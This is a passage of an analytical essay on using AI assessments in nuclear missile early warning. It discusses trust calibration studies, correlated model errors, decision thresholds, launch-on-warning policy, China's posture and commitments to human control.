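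The Soviet display would have failed on both counts. It kept its highest rating while other operators registered nothing, and it didn't show how the system had performed when the sun was in that position. With the Chinese ship, an official could have asked the analyst which manifest entry, if different, would have changed the conclusion. If the analyst couldn't answer, the official would have had a reason to recheck the manifest before any aircraft took off.

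## What could help users set their reliance without a record?

An officer who knows that warning software has never assessed a real attack still has to decide how much weight to give its assessment. Designers can change what the officer sees, and commanders can change how officers train and whom they consult. Most experiments on these measures have used online volunteers who judged incomes, house prices or photographs, so the experiments are better evidence of how people read a display than of how a warning crew would behave.

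### Showing the evidence instead of a verdict

Software can give a verdict, such as "attack, 97 percent", or it can report what the sensors measured and how strongly each measurement favours an attack over innocent causes. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller argued for showing the evidence. In his design, the software need not recommend anything. It helps people rule out unlikely explanations, then gives the evidence for and against any they want to examine.

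Likelihood ratios suit this kind of display because they leave out the prior probability, so the user can see the political situation separately and is less likely to count it twice. Their logarithms are easier to use because they can be added. In base-10 logarithms, the worked example's alarm adds 3.5 and a working radar that detects nothing subtracts 1, which leaves 2.5 in favour of an attack. In a severe crisis, the prior is about minus 2, so the total is 0.5, or odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of an attack. On an ordinary day, the prior is about minus 5, so the total is minus 2.5, or about 300 to 1 against.

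Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a display of this type on 302 people, who had to decide whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses.

| | Saw the model's answer | Saw evidence for every price |
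|---|---:|---:|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 24% |

People who saw all the evidence also made somewhat better probability estimates and took no longer. But when a model is wrong half the time, any display that makes people rely on it less will look better. If these rates held for a model that was right more than about three quarters of the time, the evidence display would cause people to reject more good answers than bad ones.

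The display also failed when the evidence was misleading. In a follow-up, the evidence for one house pointed to a medium price, but the true price was high. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium. A warning officer would be just as vulnerable to a reflection that looked like a missile in every respect the software measured.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a similar experiment that found no benefit. In it, 375 people estimated the chance that someone earned more than the median income. Those who saw evidence for and against did no better than those with no AI, and they took 52 to 57 seconds per estimate instead of 41. When people had to click to see the evidence, only 63 percent looked at both sides every time. They made only four estimates, so they had little chance to get used to the display.

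Research on pilots gives another reason to avoid telling people what to do. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Some had a display that described the icing, and others had one that told them how to respond. Accurate information helped both groups, but wrong information made them perform worse than pilots with no aid, especially when it came as a command.

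Likelihood ratios are also easy to misread. NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* describes mock jurors who found ratios of 450 and 495,000 about equally incriminating. More than half took weak evidence of guilt as a sign of innocence. People also often mistake the ratio for the odds. An officer who took the alarm's likelihood ratio of 3,285 in the worked example for the odds of an attack would be more than 99.9 percent sure of one, when the correct figure on an ordinary day is 3 percent.

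According to *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, people judged more accurately when they learned how often forensic examiners had been right and wrong in the past. Warning officers could have the same information about a machine's launch assessments, but it doesn't exist for attack assessments. The lack of real attacks also limits the likelihood ratios. Engineers can estimate how often a real launch produces a certain heat reading, but they would have to guess how often a real attack is preceded by a sudden silence on the enemy's radio networks. If a display gave both ratios in the same typeface, users couldn't tell which was a guess, so guessed ratios should be labeled or left blank.

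### Displaying the system's confidence

A confidence score is meant to help users decide when to rely on the software and when to rely on their own judgment. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this on 72 online workers, who predicted with a model's help whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers who saw the model's confidence scores, which were well calibrated, adopted its answers more often when its confidence was above 80 percent. Those who didn't see the scores adopted its answers at about the same rate regardless of its confidence.

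The scores brought trust closer to reliability, but the final answers were no more accurate. The same people were hard to classify for both the model and the workers, so the workers couldn't improve on the model's answers when its confidence was low. A warning officer may do better by checking a radar that the software hasn't used. Explanations of how each fact had affected the model's answer didn't help workers decide when to trust it, though only nine people tested them. In other tasks, people may also pay less attention to the model's confidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to the AI's answer.

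Confidence scores can also be wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify American cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. For some participants, the AI's stated confidence averaged 80 percent. Only 26 percent of this group noticed that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right.

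In a second experiment, another 126 people learned at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and found out which answers were correct during ten practice photographs. With this support, 74 percent recognised the overconfidence. They adopted less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, and they gained no more accuracy from the AI than the people without support had. They had come to doubt its answers as well as its confidence scores, although it was right exactly as often as before. They could instead have treated a confidence score of 80 percent as 70 percent and kept using the AI.

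People can learn that kind of correction if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's confidence in each of 50 answers, asked them to judge whether the answer was right, and told them immediately whether it was. People given an overconfident AI judged correctly 55 percent of the time in the first ten trials and 87 percent in the last ten. The pattern was harder to learn when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44 percent of that group failed to learn it.

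Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation:

*log-odds the user believes = b + w × log-odds the AI states*

Here *b* is the user's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much the user responds to its confidence. After each answer, the user adjusts both in proportion to the error. An officer who learned this way from only false alarms would lower *b* after each one, and would also lower *w* whenever the system had been more than 50 percent confident. After enough false alarms, the officer would disregard high confidence, even if the system would be far more confident in a real attack. People in the experiment could learn to use the confidence scores because half of the AI's answers were right.

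In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army's research laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues say that confidence measures must be accurate if they are to guide trust. Engineers can make them accurate for launches but not for attacks. The experiments with miscalibrated scores suggest that most users wouldn't notice if the confidence figure for an attack were wrong.

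### Letting the system decline to judge

Software can also withhold its assessment when an input looks unfamiliar. Tests for unfamiliar inputs are imperfect, but they are worth using because people have the least knowledge to check a wrong assessment against when conditions are unfamiliar to them. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, wrong information was especially harmful when the icing conditions were unfamiliar to the pilots.

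The software could decline to make some assessments and still make others. For example, it could report a launch with 95 percent confidence and predict where the missile will land, but give no probability that an attack is under way. This would limit its assessments to the kinds engineers have been able to test. It would also keep users from trusting a judgment about intent just because the software has a good record on launches.

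The main objection is that a real attack would probably be unfamiliar, so the system would decline most often when officers most needed it. Officers would then have to judge the hard cases themselves, and they may be no better at them. In the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the workers were less accurate than the model even on the cases where it was least confident, although the gap was smaller there.

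Officers would also have to decide what a refusal means. Suppose the software declines to judge half of real attacks and one in ten false alarms. A refusal would then multiply the odds of an attack by five. But if false alarms looked so unfamiliar in a crisis that the software declined to judge half of them too, a refusal would not change the odds. Engineers can measure how often the software declines to judge false alarms in peacetime, but they can only guess at the rates for a crisis or a real attack. An officer who treated a refusal as reassurance, or as a second alarm, would be relying on one of those guesses. The procedure should instead name someone to look at the raw data after a refusal.

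### Staging failures in training

Instructors can make the AI fail in an exercise so that officers learn what a failure looks like. In the simulated North Korean crisis, participants who had seen one failure were much less likely to follow bad advice later, perhaps only because they had begun to ignore the AI's advice altogether. Training has to make officers less likely to accept wrong assessments without making them less likely to accept correct ones, and an exercise can test this only if it includes both. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the problem.

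| | Accepts correct assessments | Accepts wrong assessments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 90% | 60% |
| After learning to distrust the AI in general | 60% | 30% |
| After learning to recognise its failures | 90% | 30% |

An instructor who tested trainees only on wrong assessments would record the same success in both of the lower rows.

The content of the training seems to determine its effect. People whom Li and colleagues warned about an overconfident AI became more distrustful in general. People in the experiment by Li and Steyvers learned to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. With the overconfident AI, they accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers at first and 19 percent by the end, when they still accepted 92 percent of its right ones. They had many trials, an even mix of right and wrong answers, and a visible sign that distinguished the two.

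A warning exercise could follow the same pattern, with simulated attacks that the AI recognises, attacks that it misses, false alarms that it explains correctly and false alarms that it mistakes for attacks. Instructors should base the false alarms on real incidents where they can. The rocket body over Oregon and the failed chip of 1980 left real clues, so officers who learn to look for them learn what actual false alarms look like. Instructors would have to invent the clues for missed attacks, and trainees might become good at spotting the habits of whoever wrote the exercise.

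The proportion of wrong assessments in training is also artificial. If half of the AI's assessments in training are wrong, officers may come to expect the same in service, and nobody can tell them what the true proportion would be in a crisis. An officer who watched the AI fail in an exercise might also still distrust it after engineers had fixed the problem. According to Marusich and colleagues, people react more strongly to a system's failures than to its successes, and their trust can lag well behind a change in its reliability.

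### Seeking independent confirmation

Agreement between two sources is strong evidence only if they are rarely wrong together. Dual phenomenology applies this idea to sensors, and a command could apply it to software by running two models built by different teams.

Suppose an alarm sounds on an ordinary day, and the chance that it signals a real attack is 3 percent. Two models then examine it. Each would confirm 90 percent of real attacks and 10 percent of false alarms. If their errors are independent, both would confirm 81 percent of real attacks but only 1 percent of false alarms, so confirmation by both multiplies the odds of an attack by 81.

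If half of each model's errors instead come from a shared cause, such as mislabelled training data or a faulty satellite feed, that cause makes both models wrong in 5 percent of false alarms. They also err together by chance in about another 0.3 percent, for a total of about 5.3 percent, more than five times the figure for independent models. If their misses overlap in the same way, both will confirm about 85 percent of real attacks. Their agreement then multiplies the odds of a real attack by only about 16.

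| Share of each model's errors with a common cause | Agreement multiplies the odds by | Probability of attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 81 | 73% |
| One tenth | 45 | 60% |
| Half | 16 | 35% |
| All | 9 | 23% |

In the bottom row the second model adds nothing, because a single model would also multiply the odds by nine. If even a tenth of the errors have a common cause, the factor by which agreement multiplies the odds falls by almost half.

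Engineers could measure part of this overlap without a real attack by replaying NORAD's 999 evaluations of possible threats, if the raw data survive, and counting the false alarms that both models confirm. Independent models with these error rates would both be wrong in about 10 evaluations, and models that shared half of their errors would both be wrong in about 53, a difference large enough to detect. The replay could not reveal faults that appear only in a crisis, or whether the two models would miss the same attack.

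An officer can be an independent source too, but only before seeing what the AI has concluded. Marusich and colleagues list ways to protect that independence, such as asking people to decide first or delaying the AI's recommendation. But Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists made less use of AI advice when they had already reached their own view, even though the AI was more accurate. Delay also matters in missile warning, though an officer can write down a first judgment such as "probably a reflection" in a few seconds.

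### Why a warning label is not enough

The easiest measure to add is a notice that the AI can make mistakes. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that keeps a running score of how much its user seems to trust it and another of how trustworthy it has been. When the first score was too high relative to the second, the screen displayed a message: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." This message was the only response on 26 steps where the user appeared to trust the chatbot too much, and the user's trust score stayed the same on 21 of them.

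Only 15 real users took part, each working on hiring, finance or legal tasks with made-up data. A hidden researcher inserted faults into the chatbot's answers and rated how serious they were, and those ratings determined the trustworthiness score. The label "too much trust" therefore depended partly on the researcher's opinion. No comparison group worked without the messages. A user who checked an answer because of a message and found nothing wrong would have had no reason to trust the chatbot less. Ding and colleagues say their results describe the prototype, not users in general.

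The finding is still plausible. A notice that appears beside every assessment, right or wrong, gives no information about the one on the screen. The users were also slow to react to actual faults, since their trust scores didn't change after 16 of the 25 inserted faults. When the chatbot was then told to correct or explain its answer, the scores rose on 14 of 21 steps, fell on five and didn't change on two.

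### Can trust rest on how the system was made?

A military command could also repeat a mistake made with the prototype. Ding and colleagues needed a trustworthiness score for the chatbot before anyone had used it, so they set the score at 0.925, based on the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test. The 15 users' own trust scores started at an average of 0.658, so the software classified all of them as trusting the chatbot too little before they had asked it anything. Ding and colleagues now recommend starting from evidence about the specific task, or leaving the comparison between the two scores undefined until such evidence exists.

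When performance is unknown, Lee and See's other two bases for trust remain, process (how the system works) and purpose (why people built it). Such information can affect what people do. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2008 study of a device that helps soldiers tell friend from enemy. Participants who knew the device's reliability trusted it and relied on it more than those who didn't. In a 1994 study, by contrast, information about an advice system improved people's sense of its reliability but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. The West Point cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested, even though the description meant nothing in their experiment.

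Describing software as "extensively tested" is useful only if users are also told what the tests covered. An officer could ask which events the engineers tested it on, who chose them, which ones the software got wrong, and whether anyone has changed the software since. Good answers would justify trusting that the software does what its designers intended, but they could not show that the designers were right about what an attack would look like.

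An officer who knows what a warning system was designed to do can tell which way it is likely to err. If the contractor's task was to reduce false tracks, the software's silence deserves less trust than its alarms. If the task was to miss nothing, the reverse is true. This helps the officer decide which outputs to check first, though it doesn't provide a hit rate.

Who may inspect the system also matters. A company that profits from a particular design has a reason to play down its weaknesses, and Nuño and Standley saw that problem in the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. An inspector from outside the company and the programme office has less reason to do so, but can help only if they can see the failures and report them to the people on watch. Reading the program reveals little if the system is a neural network, so the inspector would need the training data, the test results and the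 freedom to run new tests. Secrecy limits the number of inspectors, and a smaller group will think of fewer ways the system could fail.

### What an officer's confidence adds

A president with perhaps three minutes to decide has no time to learn what a likelihood ratio is or ask who tested the software. The president has to rely on officers, who rely on engineers and inspectors, and most of that trust has to be established before the alarm.

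An officer who tells the president "I have high confidence" may be adding evidence or only repeating the AI. The calculation for two models applies here too. If the officer checked the raw data first and is as accurate as the second model, with independent errors, the endorsement multiplies the odds of an attack by nine. If the officer only read the AI's assessment and found nothing to object to, the endorsement may add almost nothing. The president hears the same words either way and may find them equally persuasive, because people in the aircraft experiments followed human advice about as readily as AI advice.

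The president needs to know what the officer thought before seeing the AI's verdict, and which claim the officer's confidence refers to. An officer might report high confidence that several missiles are in flight, because satellites and radars both track them, but only moderate confidence in the number. The officer might add that there is no tested basis for judging intent. All of this takes about 15 seconds to say. NORAD reported "high confidence" in the Mount Hebo case without distinguishing among these claims.

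Officers can also answer questions that a confidence score can't, such as what else could explain the data or what the next radar should detect if the attack is real. They may know that a sensor was under repair that morning. But nobody has been able to check an officer's confidence about a nuclear attack against a real one either. Commands could at least have officers state the probability that each possible threat is an attack before its cause is known, and score those estimates afterwards. If an officer often gave high probabilities to falling rocket bodies, that officer's confidence would be a poor guide in a crisis. A good score would show that an officer rarely mistakes a false alarm for an attack, but not whether the officer would recognise a real attack.

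## How much should depend on an assessment whose reliability is unknown?

Nobody can measure how often a warning system would recognise a real attack, but commanders can choose which actions to take based on its assessment. An alarm that is too weak to justify firing a ballistic missile, which nobody can call back, may still be a good reason to wake the president. If the alarm turns out to be false, any bombers that took off can return to base.

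### The probability each action needs

Decision theory has a simple rule for how likely an attack must be before an action makes sense. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *F* the cost of acting when there is no attack, and *M* the cost of failing to act when there is one. Acting carries an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and not acting carries an average loss of *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

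*p > F ÷ (F + M)*

The costs in this table are illustrative, on a scale where waking the president for nothing costs 1.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly | Cost of failing to act | Act if the probability of attack is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wake the president | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Launch land-based missiles | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

Failing to launch during a real attack would do much less harm than launching by mistake, because a launch would not stop the incoming missiles. It would use American missiles that the attack might otherwise destroy in their silos, but submarines could retaliate later in either case.

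In the worked example, an alarm on an ordinary day has a 3 percent chance of signaling a real attack, which is enough to wake the president but far too low to justify a launch. In a severe crisis, the same alarm has a 97 percent chance, just above the threshold for launching. But the probability drops to 77 percent with a prior of 1 in 1,000, or to 25 percent if false alarms are a hundred times more common. Waking the president makes sense at any of these probabilities, so doubts about the system hardly affect that decision, but they could easily reverse a decision to launch.

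The rule compares acting now with losing the chance to act. If a president can wait two minutes for a radar report and still launch in time, waiting is better than applying the rule to the first alarm.

Steps that leaders can reverse may still be dangerous. In 1983, during a NATO exercise that simulated nuclear war, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. An American general, Leonard Perroots, recommended against raising US readiness in response. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) recounts that an official review later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision", because Perroots hadn't known how much the political situation had changed. Soviet officers might have taken a higher American alert as a sign that the exercise was cover for a real attack. A mistaken precaution can therefore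 do far more harm in a crisis than in normal times.

### Waiting for proof

Since 1979 the United States has kept an option called launch under attack, which means firing after a warning but before the incoming missiles land. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) recommends replacing it with "decide under attack", a proposal from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order a delayed retaliation, which forces would carry out even if the president had since died or lost contact. The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. Retaliation would depend on proof of an attack, such as more sensor data or the impact itself.

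A delayed order makes a false alarm much less harmful. If one cancellation in 100 failed to get through, the average harm from giving the order by mistake would fall from 1,000 to 10. A president might then reasonably give the order at a lower probability of attack, so mistaken orders would be more common. But a president who gave a delayed order at a 50 percent chance of attack would run a 0.5 percent risk of a mistaken launch, compared with almost 5 percent for one who launched immediately at the 95 percent threshold.

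This depends on the cancellation getting through. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could fake an attack on several systems at once, provoke an order and then disrupt communications. They reply that other channels would still work because the warning was false and no missile had destroyed them. That is less reassuring if a conventional war or a cyberattack has already damaged those channels. Commands can at least practise cancelling an order and count the failures, but they have no similar way to measure the system's hit rate.

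### Keeping the option to launch

Launch under attack began in the 1970s as a response to the fear that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos, along with the command posts, and leave the United States unable to retaliate. Its main benefit is supposed to be deterrence, since an enemy who expects the American missiles to be launched before its own arrive has less to gain from striking first. The decision rule leaves out this benefit because it includes only what happens after an alarm.

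In *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, testimony to Congress on behalf of the US Air Force, Gebara (2026) called land-based missiles the most responsive part of the nuclear force and said that their readiness, number and wide dispersal make them extremely difficult to target. Gebara was arguing for modernising the missiles, not for firing them on warning, but supporters of firing on warning can add that a ready missile deters less if the enemy knows it will stay in its silo.

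Falcone and colleagues answer with simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survived a first strike. Another analysis they cite found that the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it, because many of the Russian silos on the target list would be empty. These findings weaken the argument about silos. The argument about command centres is unaffected, because surviving missiles are useless if nobody can order their launch, which is the problem the delayed order is meant to solve.

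Falcone and colleagues also argue that just having the option pushes a president to hurry, because doing nothing becomes a choice with political consequences. A president can decline, but that is harder while officers count down the minutes. Sankaran quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who thought that anyone who promised a totally safe and reliable way to launch on warning was a fool.

A country with missile submarines at sea has a stronger case for waiting than for acting at once. The case for waiting is weaker for a country that depends on silos a first strike could destroy. It would weaken even for the United States if an enemy learned to find its submarines.

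### Using AI to gain time

Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI could recognise patterns in sensor data faster than people can, giving leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. A leader with more time can wait for a reading from another sensor instead of acting on the first alarm. Agahi adds that software could look for unusual readings that indicate a faulty sensor.

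Sankaran proposes a more unusual tool, an algorithm that would look for evidence that an alarm is false. Engineers would train it on earlier false alarms. Officers such as Petrov had to rely partly on a gut feeling, and this software could give officers in that position reasons to doubt an alarm.

An error by this software would do less harm than an error by software that argued for a launch. In the table, the harm is 50 for wrongly talking a president out of a launch and 1,000 for wrongly talking one into it. But an innocent explanation from the software is informative only if the software would usually fail to find one in a real attack. Suppose it finds a convincing explanation for 80 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of real attacks. An explanation would then divide the odds of an attack by eight. If the software also found one for 80 percent of real attacks, an explanation wouldn't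 change the odds. Engineers can measure the percentage for false alarms, but not for real attacks.

Software can also save only a limited amount of time. Sankaran puts a missile's flight time at eight to 35 minutes. Falcone and colleagues allow five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves only three minutes of the shortest flight for detection, assessment and the decision. Software could save more time on a 30-minute flight. If it cut the assessment from ten minutes to five, the president could have five more minutes to think.

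Commanders might use those minutes to respond faster instead. According to War on the Rocks, official statements from nuclear powers often present AI as a way to make faster and better-informed decisions, which is different from having longer to decide. The conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder (2026)* argues that AI advice in nuclear crises may speed up decisions to use force and bias leaders towards aggression. This objection applies more strongly to software that recommends a response than to software that checks whether a sensor is broken.

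### Keeping opaque models out

Messmer also explains the case for caution, which is that operators may have neither the time nor the information to challenge a neural network's wrong conclusion.

Falcone and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional sergeant at Buckley in 2028. The sergeant has always checked alarms against the sensor settings and raw data, but new machine-learning tools have made the raw data inaccessible, and the sergeant has less than two minutes to report.

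In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine-learning tools too immature to work without human control in nuclear operations. AI has improved greatly since then, but engineers still have no data from a nuclear attack to test it on.

But opacity alone is a poor reason to exclude a model. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 came from systems without neural networks, and engineers can test an opaque classifier against thousands of real launches without understanding how it works. The case for exclusion is strongest when software judges whether an attack is under way, because engineers who don't understand the model also have no real attacks to test it against.

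Even if the warning centre doesn't use these models, their conclusions might still reach it. Under NORAD's Cold War rules for a crisis, intelligence about the enemy's intentions counted as much as a satellite or radar report. A false AI-assisted intelligence report, like the one about the Chinese ship, could therefore help turn a single sensor's error into a high-confidence warning.

A ban that lasts until models are "better understood" also needs a test for ending it. For launch detection, engineers could require good results on missile types left out of the training data. For judging an attack, there may be no adequate test, in which case the ban would be permanent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for all nuclear-armed countries to review their systems with AI in mind. These reviews could set the tests before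 governments install the software.

### Why China may weigh the errors differently

If the loss from failing to launch were 500 instead of 50, the threshold in the table would fall from 95 percent to 67 percent. A country might face a loss that large if it had few missiles and a first strike could destroy most of them. Two governments could therefore receive the same assessment, agree on how likely an attack was, and still make different choices. Horowitz and colleagues expect governments that fear for their ability to retaliate to accept riskier forms of automation.

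Lora Saalman, a researcher who studies China's nuclear policy, examined this difference in a 2018 article on "false negatives", or missed detections. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that the article drew on 904 Chinese-language technical writings about AI. These focused mainly on preventing missed detections, whereas American military analysts had other priorities. In the EastWest Institute interview *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, the interviewer links the Chinese concern to an American nuclear first strike. Saalman warns that shorter decision times and heavier use of outside data could lead to miscalculation, and that outsiders could manipulate the data.

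Technical papers are indirect evidence of what leaders think. Engineers often write about missed detections because their job is to make sensors more sensitive. But the fear also appears in strategic writing. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report arguing that AI could increase Chinese and Russian fears of the United States tracking their mobile missile launchers. Leaders who expected to lose those launchers would feel more pressure to fire first. The report also expressed hope that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information when they didn't trust each other.

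Chinese experts worry about false alarms too. Richter and Tom cite a 2021 article in the Chinese military's newspaper that used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably prefers technical remedies to political safeguards that would slow its response.

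### What is known of China's move towards launch on warning

China is building the means to fire before an enemy's missiles land, a capability the Pentagon calls early warning counterstrike. The Pentagon's December 2025 report, as quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, said that China "probably made progress" towards this capability in 2024 and would likely keep refining it for the rest of the decade. In April 2026, Gebara went further, describing "a policy shift" towards such a posture.

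The Pentagon's hedged wording is about what China can do, while Gebara's is about what China intends, which is harder to know. Gebara was also asking Congress for money. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, notes that the Pentagon report concentrated on new information, so an earlier finding it left out may still stand.

China's statements are compatible with either reading. Saalman writes that China's November 2025 white paper on arms control lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the country's nuclear capabilities, and repeats the promise never to use nuclear weapons first. If China fired on a warning, whether it kept that promise would depend on whether the warning was correct. Its leaders could say they had kept it if the other side had launched first, but if the alarm was false, they would have broken it without knowing.

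Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm rule of dual phenomenology, although it has built both satellites and radars. Chinese researchers have instead worked on software that merges data from several sensors into one assessment. Merging the data can reduce the effect of noise and keep the system working if a sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the merged assessment can't tell whether two kinds of sensor detected the missile independently.

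This conclusion rests largely on what Chinese journals discuss, and a secret rule might leave no trace in them. Richter and Tom say they can't be highly confident. Evidence that China's software also produces a separate assessment for each type of sensor would make such a rule more likely. Public evidence supports a growing capability to launch on warning, but it is much weaker on whether Chinese leaders have decided to do so and how much they would rely on AI.

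### Promises of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The table summarises the main commitments that Saalman describes.

| Commitment | What it promises |
|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024, with 63 countries | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
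| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | Human control over "all relevant weapons systems", and ultimate human responsibility |

China and India have not endorsed the Blueprint, which came out of a series of summits on military AI. The Chinese white paper doesn't single out nuclear weapons, as China's statement with Biden did, but it doesn't withdraw that statement. The Trump administration had not published a new posture review when Saalman wrote in February 2026, but STRATCOM had repeated the American promise in 2025. India's published rules date from 2003 and allow only a political council chaired by the prime minister to authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

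Messmer describes the Biden–Xi statement as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions and wants all nuclear-armed states to join it. The promise is narrower than that, and a president could keep it while relying entirely on an AI assessment. An officer could also satisfy the American promise about "informing" the president by reading the assessment and passing it on.

This problem is older than AI. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". That person can stop a launch but may have no independent reason to do so.

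Slovic and Lin (2026), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could contribute to a nuclear war while people "nominally remain in charge". It could do so by shaping the information that reaches leaders, without launching a weapon or even recommending a strike. They add that accurate information may not be enough, since people have trouble grasping what very large numbers of deaths mean.

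Their evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, who read about a hypothetical ground war with Iran that the United States could win. One group could choose a nuclear strike that would end the war sooner but kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 31.6 percent preferred it to fighting on. For another group the strike would kill 2 million, and 27.6 percent preferred it. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40 percent because the smaller one now looked moderate.

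Slovic and Lin interpret the similar support for the two strikes as a sign that people are insensitive to the size of large death tolls. Some participants may instead have supported or opposed using nuclear weapons whatever the number of deaths. The survey also asked members of the public about starting a nuclear attack, not about responding to a warning of one. Even so, it points to a second weakness in decisions based on a warning. The decision rule requires an estimate of harm as well as a probability, and a leader who barely distinguishes 100,000 deaths from 2 million would misjudge the harm even if the probability were right. Support also changed when both strikes appeared together, which suggests that software could influence a leader through the options it lists.

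Slovic and Lin want institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their worst impulses. For warning, a government could promise that no launch order would rest on an AI assessment alone, or that a merged verdict would never count as two independent confirmations. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons (2025)* recognises that other countries would struggle to check such promises, and recommends that countries also limit themselves. A country has good reason to do so even if its rivals don't, because the limits would make it less likely to start a nuclear war over its own false alarm.
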